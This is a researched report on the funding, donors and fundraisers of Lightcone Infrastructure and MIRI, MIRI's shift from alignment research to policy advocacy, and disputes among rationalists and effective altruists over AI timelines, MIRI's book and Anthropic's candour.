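Lighthaven charged roughly $100 to $250 per person per day when it opened for bookings in 2023, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*. At those rates, a three-day conference for 300 people would cost $90,000 to $225,000. Lightcone offered lower prices to projects it considered good for the world, and rented to a wider range of customers to help cover its costs.

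Lightcone later used a more unusual pricing method with organisations it already knew. Each organiser stated the most it would pay before choosing another venue, Lightcone estimated the extra cost of hosting the event, and they set the price halfway between. For example, if a charity would pay up to $100,000 for a retreat that costs Lighthaven $50,000 to host, it pays $75,000 and each side gains $25,000. The method relies on organisers answering honestly, since they could get a lower price by understating their maximum.

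On average, organisers valued their events at about twice the cost of hosting them, as in this example. Habryka concluded that the events were worth about a third more than customers paid. If that was true of all the 2025 events, customers received about $1 million in value that Lighthaven didn't charge for, more than twice its shortfall that year. The loss was therefore partly due to Lighthaven's choice to charge less than the events were worth to customers. One reader suggested charging regular customers nearly the most they would pay, since they would lose the whole benefit if Lighthaven closed. Habryka had already said he expected to raise prices.

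He also thinks charging people has improved Lightcone's relationships with them. At the Lightcone Offices, where the team gave away most of what it provided, he found the incentives stranger and people more sycophantic. Paying customers can complain or leave more easily than people who depend on their host's generosity.

### Customers who depend on EA grants

Lighthaven's most important customer in 2025 was MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS booked the campus for a total of five months and paid about $1.2 million, or 38% of Lighthaven's revenue. Open Philanthropy has been one of the main funders of MATS, so Lightcone probably still received some Good Ventures money as rent, even though Good Ventures would no longer fund it directly.

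What MATS paid is a large sum for Lightcone, whose last Open Philanthropy grant averaged only slightly more, about $1.5 million a year. Rent is worth less to Lightcone than a grant of the same size because some of it goes toward hosting the customer. Habryka guessed that for many weeks of 2026, a $100,000 booking would be worth about as much to Lightcone as a $70,000 donation.

Lightcone Infrastructure says Lighthaven hosted more than 35 programmes and large events in a year. Lightcone's public calendar lists events but not what each customer paid, so we can estimate only roughly how much of the remaining $2 million in 2025 revenue came from customers that relied on EA grants. The grant-dependent share of 2025 revenue was 38% if none of that $2 million came from such customers, and 69% if half of it did.

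The true figure is probably between the two. Some regular events, such as the Progress Conference, on technological and economic progress, and Manifest, a forecasting conference, have little to do with EA grants. Lightcone's own events get most of their money from attendees. LessOnline, its annual festival for bloggers, drew more than 600 people in 2025 and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. Inkhaven, where 41 writers each published a blog post every day in November, probably brought in between $160,000 and $240,000 from fees and sponsors. But many of the smaller programmes work on AI safety, where Coefficient Giving is a dominant funder. A reasonable guess is that about half of Lighthaven's revenue came from organisations that relied substantially on EA grants.

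This would make Lightcone indirectly dependent on EA. Suppose Coefficient Giving cut its grant to MATS, and MATS spent a third less on renting space. Lighthaven would lose $400,000, enough to double its 2025 shortfall, even though Coefficient Giving had made no decision about Lightcone. A general retreat from AI safety would be worse, because many customers would have to cut back at once.

A funder has less power over Lighthaven when it funds Lighthaven's customers than when it gives Lighthaven a grant. Coefficient Giving doesn't decide what MATS pays for a room, and Lighthaven can offer the same dates to someone else if MATS leaves. In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that MATS was moving its next summer programme to its own premises. Habryka expected this to raise Lighthaven's revenue in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other customer. But he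 didn't think Lighthaven could fill all the empty dates in 2026.

His forecast that revenue would still rise slightly is encouraging. If he is right, Lighthaven will have replaced much of its largest customer's rent within a year. Lightcone has never done that with a funder of similar size.

### Mikhail Samin's objection

A venue that needs customers may be tempted to accept ones its donors dislike. Mikhail Samin, who had once donated to Lightcone, argued in 2025 that Lighthaven had already done so. He objected to it hosting an event where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke, but was more troubled by Habryka's statement that he would rent the campus to teams from the leading AI companies. Lightcone had told donors that Lighthaven existed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and Samin thought many of them would not knowingly have subsidised a venue for companies they considered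 a threat to those prospects. He said some of his friends regretted donating.

Samin compared Lighthaven to a good hotel, which people might happily pay to use but would be unlikely to support with donations. He also believed that LessWrong cost far more to run than it needed to, and that Habryka could not be trusted with sensitive plans. Samin had told Habryka about another group's plans so that the two could coordinate, and immediately afterwards asked him to use the information only for that. Habryka had already told some people, and he refused because he had not agreed to any conditions beforehand. Samin left out so many details that readers found this complaint hard to judge.

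Habryka rejected the comparison with a hotel, saying that Lighthaven seeks out customers whose work it considers valuable and charges more, sometimes enormously more, when it thinks an event might do harm. He might give Google DeepMind's alignment team a discount and charge Anthropic's slightly more. A team working to make OpenAI's models more capable would pay a much higher premium. But he would not stop the Progress Conference from inviting Altman, because a ban on speakers he disagreed with would put everyone around him under pressure to conform.

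Samin replied that this was a change. In 2024 Habryka had written that he would rent to AI companies for a fair price, "and maybe somewhat more as a tax". Habryka insisted that his policy had never changed and that he had explained it several times.

Habryka is right that Lighthaven isn't an impartial business, since it regularly gives up revenue to support work it likes. But his 2024 statement suggests a much smaller surcharge than the one he later described, so Samin had some reason to be surprised. Charging OpenAI a high price also wouldn't satisfy a donor who thinks it should get no help at all.

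Samin mainly asked Lightcone to make the policy clear to donors before they gave. He did not have the same complaint about Manifest and its controversial guests, because he thought hosting them was consistent with how Lightcone presented itself. His argument could still affect Lightcone's finances, because most of its donations now come from individuals, who can withdraw their support over a booking policy just as Good Ventures did over the people rationalists associated with.

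### The fundraisers for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, Lightcone set a fundraising target of $3 million for the coming year, in three stages. The first million would pay the overdue interest and keep the organisation open until May, the second would fund it until the next interest payment in November, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of the year. About 600 people gave just over $2 million, an average of more than $3,000 each.

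By the following December, Lightcone had spent a net $3.1 million, almost exactly what it had received in donations over the year. Lighthaven accounted for $1.4 million of this, including the overdue interest, and LessWrong and the other projects accounted for $1.7 million. Lightcone had less than a month's spending left in the bank.

In the second appeal, for 2026, Habryka hoped to raise $3 million, needed $2 million to carry on as before, and expected to close Lightcone if it raised less than $1.4 million. If it had raised exactly $1.4 million, he would have mortgaged the neighbouring property, which would have cost about $70,000 a year in interest and perhaps $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income from Lighthaven.

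The total on the fundraiser's Every.org page is about $57,000 above the level at which Lightcone would have closed. Even with SFF's match, the total would be about $1.64 million, or roughly $360,000 less than Lightcone needed to continue as before. The actual shortfall may have been smaller, because donors can also give stock, cryptocurrency or cash directly. Lightcone stayed open and had enough staff to launch Lightcone Commons in July 2026.

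The margin was so narrow that a few individual decisions could have changed the outcome. One person who had given $100,000 the year before gave nothing this time because they had lost enthusiasm for most of Lightcone's projects. The Every.org total cleared the threshold by less than that amount. A couple who gave $100,000, about twice their previous donation, said they gave more because they had more money available, not because they were twice as impressed with Lightcone's work. Individual donors are harder for any one person to control than a foundation, but they are not necessarily more predictable.

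Habryka expected Anthropic employees to start giving away billions of dollars if the company went public. When a reader asked whether a few of them might cover Lightcone's needs, he replied that he would not want more than about 40% of Lightcone's funding to come from people who work at the leading AI companies. He argued that even a large group of them would tend to share opinions, and that Lightcone would feel pressure not to say things that might make them all stop giving. He would still prefer twenty such donors who disagreed with one another to Open Philanthropy alone, and said he intensely regretted having relied on it so much.

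## MIRI's move to public advocacy and who pays for it

MIRI was raising money in December 2025 from a much safer position than Lightcone, which was struggling to stay open. MIRI still had about $10 million, largely thanks to cryptocurrency gifts in 2021. But the donors had been supporting a research institute, and MIRI had since spent much of their money on a campaign to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. It did not know whether they or anyone else would pay for the campaign to continue.

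### Why MIRI lost hope in research

In 2017 MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research. Soares reported in December 2020 that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI cut back its research and spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It settled on one in 2023 and announced in its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

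The argument was mostly about timing. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). MIRI thought alignment research was far behind and that most of the field was avoiding the hardest problems. If MIRI was right, the research would come too late unless governments gave it more time.

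MIRI had been this pessimistic since at least 2021. In 2023 it became more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement calling that risk a global priority. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

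Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies was needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

A commenter on the announcement doubted that research was as hopeless as MIRI believed. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the central problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. This objection to MIRI's confidence is reasonable, but MIRI could accept it and still prefer policy, since nobody can count on a breakthrough coming before dangerous AI is built.

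### What MIRI asks governments to do

MIRI wants the major powers to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI everywhere until people understand such systems far better. It doesn't expect a halt soon, so in its *Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) it also makes a smaller request, that governments and AI companies build an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power and the legal procedures they would need to stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to.

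MIRI still hopes that people will build superintelligence one day, once they know how to do it safely. Its tax return for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), still lists among its charitable purposes implementing, if necessary, "a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals."

MIRI's technical governance team, set up in 2024, works out how a halt could operate. It has studied whether governments could monitor the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and how countries could verify that others were keeping to an agreement. In 2025 it helped Yudkowsky and Soares write a draft treaty for their book's website, then developed that into a fuller international agreement. Team members also answer government consultations and brief officials. Late in 2025, Bourgon testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee, and Aaron Scher of the governance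 team spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. MIRI says the team will next turn these broad plans into specific proposals that a sympathetic politician could use, such as the exact legislation needed to require tamper-proof monitoring of AI chips.

The communications team had two people at the start of 2024 and about seven by the end of 2025, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. It mainly tries to reach policymakers, but also the advisers they trust and the voters they want to please. It divides its output into "rock" content, such as books and websites meant to stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that respond to the news. It leaves protests to other groups.

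Gretta Duleba, who built up the team, wrote that several people had told her MIRI should be more diplomatic. She rejected the advice, partly because plenty of other organisations already took that approach. She said many employees of those organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a weaker version of their views. She also thought only the full message would persuade anyone to pass strong enough laws. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI as a result.

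Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's undiplomatic manner against it in 2016. By the time MIRI made bluntness an official strategy, it no longer received Open Philanthropy grants and had enough money to ignore such criticism. But MIRI had also been blunt when it depended on Open Philanthropy, so the strategy probably reflects its staff's convictions more than its finances.

The new team started slowly. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that its members were surprised by how much colleagues disagreed about what would persuade an audience. The team also missed its 2024 launch dates for a new website, and some members were disappointed by how little they had published.

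### Limits on lobbying

As a 501(c)(3) charity, MIRI may not support or oppose candidates for public office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities. "Substantial" is vague, so section 501(h) of the US tax code lets a charity choose a numerical limit instead. The charity may then spend on lobbying:

- 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes
- 15% of the next $500,000
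- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of anything above that, up to an overall limit of $1 million

At most a quarter of the total can go towards grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. If MIRI had chosen this option for 2025, when it spent $7.66 million, it could have spent up to about $533,000 on lobbying, including up to $133,000 on grassroots lobbying.

Much of what MIRI does is probably not lobbying in the legal sense, which generally means trying to influence specific legislation. Nonpartisan research, comments on regulations, and technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing normally don't count. A treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representatives start negotiating it. MIRI can therefore publish its own draft treaty, and tell the public that superintelligence would kill everyone, while using little of its lobbying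 allowance. A sustained campaign for a particular bill would be much harder to fit within that allowance.

The rules do constrain MIRI somewhat. A member of its communications team told an EA Forum user that its charitable status limited its work in Washington. MIRI said in its strategy announcement that it worked closely with other organisations whose legal form left them freer to advocate.

MIRI appears to run all its projects within the charity. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* mentions no subsidiary or sister organisation. Newer projects also seem to be in-house. For example, MIRI describes AI StopWatch as an experiment by its own writers and analysts. To lobby without these limits, MIRI would need to create a separate organisation, most likely a 501(c)(4), and gifts to it would not be tax-deductible.

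### The book and the projects of 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but acknowledges that this may not lead to action.

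The book has not made MIRI less dependent on donors. MIRI received $377,593 from book sales and royalties in 2025, and says producing and promoting the book cost far more. Its advertising spending rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309 in 2025, and it paid outside contractors nearly $1 million for outreach. Its total outreach spending rose by about $2 million from the year before. Even if the book accounted for only half of that increase, its income covered less than 40% of that half.

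The table shows how quickly MIRI's spending (in millions of dollars) changed. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the audit. The 2026 figures are median projections by MIRI, which may have categorized some costs differently from the audit.

| Purpose | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, including most governance work | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Outreach | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Operations and fundraising | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
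| Total | 6.5 | 7.7 | About 8 |

The figures for research and outreach almost exactly swapped. The shift away from alignment research was larger than the table shows, because the research figures include the governance team.

For 2026, MIRI planned to write less new material and help other people use what it already had. It has started AI StopWatch and published memos on AI policy. One memo, updated in October 2026, collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures about cooperating on AI. China's cooperation matters to MIRI because a worldwide halt would need its agreement. Another memo explains how an internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry. MIRI has also given away 1,000 electronic copies of the book.

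### Living on the gifts of 2021

MIRI paid for its change of direction mostly from its reserves. The next table, also in millions of dollars, combines ProPublica's figures up to 2024 with the audit for 2025. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed.

| Year | Gifts and grants | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25.8 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
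| 2024 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 15.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 12.4 |

From 2022 to 2025, new gifts covered about 22% of MIRI's spending. In 2024 its investments earned $1.4 million, more than twice what donors gave. MIRI had planned a fundraiser for that year but dropped it, partly because the stock market had done so well. In December 2024, it told supporters it had just over two years of reserves and no urgent need for money.

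An anonymous cryptocurrency investor who gave to MIRI in 2021 probably paid for more of its move to public advocacy than anyone else. The terms of the gift allowed MIRI to spend $10.6 million of it from 2023 to 2025, which is half of MIRI's total spending in those years. But the investor made the gift two years before MIRI changed course, so it isn't clear that they chose to fund advocacy.

### The December 2025 fundraiser

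MIRI likes to hold enough money for two years. With a median budget of $8 million a year, it needed $16 million. It expected to have $10 million, so it set a fundraising target of $6 million. SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million of donations, which left $4.4 million for other donors to provide.

Donors gave $1,802,437, enough to claim the whole match, which brought the total to about $3.4 million. More than 70% of the donations arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day of the year.

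MIRI had wondered whether people who supported its research would also support its advocacy. Some did. About 155 of the 350 donors had given before, and they supplied 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The other 195 were new and gave about $3,500 each on average. Neither group gave nearly enough to cover a year's work.

MIRI calls this its strongest fundraiser ever, which is true only if the SFF match is included. Its winter 2017 fundraiser attracted almost the same number of donors and raised $2.5 million, only a small part of it from matching funds. Cryptocurrency prices helped the 2017 campaign, though, so the comparison is a little unfair to the new strategy.

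MIRI posted the appeal on the EA Forum, though effective altruists were not its main audience. In the comments, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's projects and the cost of each. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each in detail, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, measurable result should send it less money. The employee said most of the forum's users were donors of that kind. MIRI posted there for the few who weren't, and because the communities shared so much history.

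The reader was not satisfied and pointed out that other flexible organisations still had to answer such questions before effectiveness-minded funders would support them. This exchange suggests that MIRI will give up some EA donations to keep its freedom of action. It can afford this as long as a few wealthy people trust its judgement.

### The gifts of early 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its target. Shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. The table shows the sources of the fundraiser money and the two later gifts.

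| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 other donors | $1.8 million | 11% |
| SFF's match | $1.6 million | 10% |
| **Total** | **$16.3 million** | |

MIRI says this money roughly tripled its reserves, though the increase was probably a little smaller. At the end of 2025 it had $11.95 million available to spend within a year, including donations from the fundraiser. The match and the two gifts bring the total to about $26.5 million, just over two and a half times the $10 million it had expected to have. That would last more than three years at the median budget for 2026.

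MIRI would have met its goal without Moskovitz's money. The fundraiser and the anonymous gift had already brought it to slightly more than $16 million, enough for the two years of spending it wanted. Moskovitz therefore gained little of the power that a donor has over an institution in trouble.

Moskovitz's influence could grow later. MIRI says the gifts will make it more confident about hiring and ambitious plans, and the upper end of its projections for 2026 was already above $10 million. If it expanded to spending $12 million a year, it would need $4 million a year more than the median budget for 2026, and few donors apart from Moskovitz have ever given MIRI that much at once. The 2017 windfall had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

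MIRI thanks Moskovitz by name for the gift but doesn't say whether the money came from him personally, from Good Ventures or through another fund, and it doesn't mention any advice from Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's total on MIRI's list of contributors, updated on 30 April 2026, is too small to include the new gift. Moskovitz isn't on the list under his own name, perhaps because he didn't ask to be. He most likely decided on the gift himself, outside Coefficient Giving's usual process, but the evidence for this is thin.

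Neither side has announced any conditions. MIRI's accounts for 2026 should show any restrictions on when or how it can spend the money. Its accounts for 2024, for instance, showed $6.1 million that it could not yet spend, most of it presumably the last instalment of the 2021 cryptocurrency gift. Moskovitz doesn't appear to have explained publicly why he gave.

### The gift and the refusal of 2024

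The gift appears to contradict what Moskovitz had written less than two years earlier, that he didn't want to be responsible for the rationalist community any more. Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to create that community, chairs MIRI's board, and MIRI says that building such communities was its main focus from about 2006 to 2012.

But most of his reasons in 2024 apply only weakly to MIRI. He objected to hosting people he loathed, but MIRI doesn't moderate LessWrong, and its own publications mostly present its staff's views, so a donor can read them and know fairly well what he is supporting. Moskovitz also had little attention to spare, and a single large gift takes much less of it than a series of small grants. If he chose MIRI himself, he didn't have to rely on Open Philanthropy's judgement. Good Ventures had also never stopped funding AI safety.

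Fear of bad publicity would not explain both Moskovitz's gift to MIRI and his exit from rationalist community building. MIRI is deliberately blunt, tells people that AI companies are on course to kill everyone, and welcomed an endorsement from Bannon. A donor who cared mainly about his image could have given anonymously, as another donor had just done. The gift therefore adds to the evidence that Moskovitz left for reasons other than reputation.

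He may also have changed his mind. In July 2026 Habryka listed him as a likely funder of Lightcone Commons, so he had become more willing to work with rationalists in at least one other way. But he could have made the gift to MIRI without changing his mind, if he had only ever objected to hosting controversial people and not to warning the public about AI. In that case, Lightcone has little reason to expect a similar gift for LessWrong or Lighthaven.

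## Disputes over strategy, candour and association

Rationalists and effective altruists have also quarrelled about matters other than grants, but not as two separate camps. Some of the sharpest replies to MIRI have come from a former employee and a rationalist blogger, and effective altruists disagree among themselves about Anthropic, their own leaders and the rationalists.

### Forecasting AI from biology

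In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive. She used the term to mean AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year.

Cotra first guessed how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computing capacity of a human brain or the work done by all animal brains during evolution. She then estimated how fast the computation available to developers was growing and, allowing for better algorithms, when it would reach the amount needed. She put the chance of this happening at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

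Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue that starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive by about 2010. Yudkowsky thought biological comparisons gave almost no information about dates, partly because he expected someone to discover a quite different way of building AI. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

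Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out to him but still found the method useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive.

Both sides turned out to be partly right. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says Cotra correctly predicted that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and came close on spending and chip prices. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Effective computation therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years. Cotra had warned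 that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

Nobody has yet found the radically different method that Yudkowsky expected. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was still right about the date, because he had argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s either through a new method or because the existing one succeeded quickly.

### Whether the forecast controlled funding

Yudkowsky (2025) made a more serious charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had overestimated how long AI would take to arrive and underestimated the risk of ruin, and that these mistakes had controlled funding. He recalled Open Philanthropy's staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the views in two reports. One was Cotra's, and the other, by Joe Carlsmith,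 put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

If he remembers this correctly, it may help explain why Open Philanthropy stopped funding MIRI. Both reports came out after Open Philanthropy's last grant to MIRI, so they could have affected a renewal but not the earlier grants.

Yudkowsky asked insiders to show that people with more alarming views had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* replied that such views had strongly affected grants. The commenter said Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety money at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because many staff thought they could do more good there. Another commenter pointed out that forecasters outside EA had done much worse. In 2022 "superforecasters", people with unusually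 good forecasting records, expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion by 2025.

A participant on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* gave evidence against the part of the charge about Oxford. The participant reported a 2017 exercise in which eight staff members at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Their median was 2034, and only two chose a date after 2035.

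The forecasts in the table are for somewhat different events, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023, and a reviewer later reran it with data from 2020 to 2025.

| Forecast | Event | Median or even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, 2017 | AI kills everyone | By January 2030 |
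| Future of Humanity Institute staff, 2017 | AGI | 2034 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with later data | AGI | 2030 |

Yudkowsky had said in advance that tolerance of dissent inside Open Philanthropy would not impress him. He compared its hedged forecasts to that of a well-dressed passenger on a sinking steamship who tells everyone the ship has a 10% chance of going down within a week. But the commenter who defended Open Philanthropy described how it chose grants, which is the evidence Yudkowsky had asked for. Without a breakdown of the grants, the dispute rests on two people's differing recollections.

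Rationalists also disagreed among themselves about Cotra's report. Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of Lightcone's directors, called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He thought she had overestimated the computation needed, and by changing her numbers he got a median of about 2030. That was close to Yudkowsky's date, though Yudkowsky considered the method worthless.

### The reception of MIRI's book

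Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of effective altruism's founders, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Twitter in September 2025 and found its arguments disappointing. He thought the worldwide halt it proposes was extremely unlikely and, if badly designed, could do harm by letting less cautious developers catch up. He also thought the proposal distracted from more practical measures.

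Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, responded with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He read MacAskill as more or less calling on governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. Shlegeris, who used to work at MIRI, told Bensinger this was "a ridiculous straw man".

MacAskill agreed that Bensinger had misread him. He put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 10%, supported monitoring of computing power, and thought the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable. He preferred to try many technical and political measures that would each help a little. He admitted that he had worded one sentence about regulation poorly and had some sympathy with readers who thought the review didn't sound worried enough.

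Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, though he still thought MacAskill had been "cagey or spin-y". He also noted that, if Shlegeris was describing MacAskill correctly, he and MacAskill agreed on a lot: both thought that the AI companies were reckless and that governments might need to slow them down. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to center the book on a much stronger claim, that superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly kill everyone. He thought it was fair for reviewers to focus on that claim.

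The strategic disagreement largely follows from that claim. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that smaller measures would fail. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked how such measures could add up to several decades of delay, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can reasonably try to halve it with modest reforms, but for someone who puts it at 95%, halving it would leave humanity only slightly more likely to survive than not.

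MacAskill also worried that MIRI's message was putting off donors. He had recently failed to interest someone rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety, because the person equated AI safety with stopping AI development and considered that a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was a big reason. One case is weak evidence, and Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million a few months later, so bluntness doesn't put off every large donor.

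Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more dismissive than MacAskill. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong to call doom inevitable, and cited 2022 estimates that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.4% to 3%. LessWrong users objected that Yudkowsky and Soares repeatedly say people can prevent the disaster by not building superintelligence. One user was more sympathetic to Robinson, because the two do think doom is close to inevitable if someone builds superintelligence with current methods.

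People outside the leadership of effective altruism also criticised the book. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent".

### Anthropic and the charge of evasiveness

The argument about candour became more heated in April 2026. Bensinger had said that effective altruism's overall effect on AI risk was only about 55% likely to be positive. Asked what the movement had done wrong, he answered on X that it had been a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. He also accused "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of playing down their concerns to look respectable and gain influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped Open Philanthropy review MIRI's research in 2016.

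Scott Alexander replied that these people had been quite open. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Karnofsky had said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. Alexander believed that without safety-minded people at the AI companies, the race would be between firms with no serious alignment teams. He accused MIRI and some campaigners for a pause of sabotaging every strategy except their own.

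Shlegeris thought both men were confused. In his view, Amodei honestly believed that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI was below 5%, which Shlegeris considered indefensible. The people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy generally put it higher, and he had never felt pressure from them to hide his worries. He advised readers to place very little trust in Bensinger's descriptions of other people's beliefs.

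Bensinger apologised for his "sloppy" wording and for seeming to condemn Open Philanthropy's staff in general, but he stood by his criticism of Anthropic. He argued that a company should be judged by its average public statement, weighted by prominence, rather than by its chief executive's most alarming interview remark. His best example was Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant". Amodei expects very powerful AI within a few years, so the remark is hard to explain as an honest disagreement with MIRI.

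Some evidence also points to secrecy around Open Philanthropy. One commenter on Yudkowsky's December 2025 post recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared publicity would draw more people into building AI without convincing them of the danger. MIRI has the same fear. Bensinger says avoiding messages that might speed up AI has constrained everything he has written there in 13 years.

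Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, had defended the quieter approach on different grounds. He thought most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, such as export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, came from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work. This is a reason to put effort into things other than public argument, but it doesn't justify misleading anyone.

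The ties between effective altruism and Anthropic are close. Karnofsky now works there and is married to one of its founders. He is still blunt about the danger, saying in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* that humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

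But some effective altruists also accuse Anthropic of being evasive, in their case about its links to their movement. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* points out that Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He also once shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano.

After the exchange, Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. Bensinger mentioned that Habryka had come to think better of people one level below Berger, Moskovitz and Amodei. Everyone involved was alarmed about AI, but they disagreed mainly about whether people who share that alarm should work for, or excuse, a company building it.

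### Habryka's case against EA's leaders

Habryka's quarrel with the movement after FTX was more personal. When Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices in March 2023, a reader asked what he had against MacAskill. Habryka, who had once worked two levels below him at the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered that in eight years he had seen about a dozen cases where MacAskill sacrificed the community's health, or something like intellectual integrity, for popularity and prestige.

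A commenter who knew MacAskill agreed that he had made mistakes but doubted that he was seeking status. The commenter had the impression that MacAskill found leadership and publicity stressful, took them on out of duty, and would have preferred an academic life. Habryka replied that people often pursue prestige because they think it will help their cause, and that the effects can be bad whatever the motive. Another user found Habryka's comment unprofessional, especially when MacAskill was already in trouble, but admitted that it was popular. Its popularity on the EA Forum suggests that many effective altruists shared Habryka's dissatisfaction.

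Habryka later talked to MacAskill and corrected some of his claims, including one that MacAskill had spent about half a year as the centre's chief executive promoting a book and meeting rich and important people. Both now believed that some of MacAskill's staff had lied to them. Habryka came to think that others had taken advantage of MacAskill more than he had realised, but said this did little to change his overall judgement.

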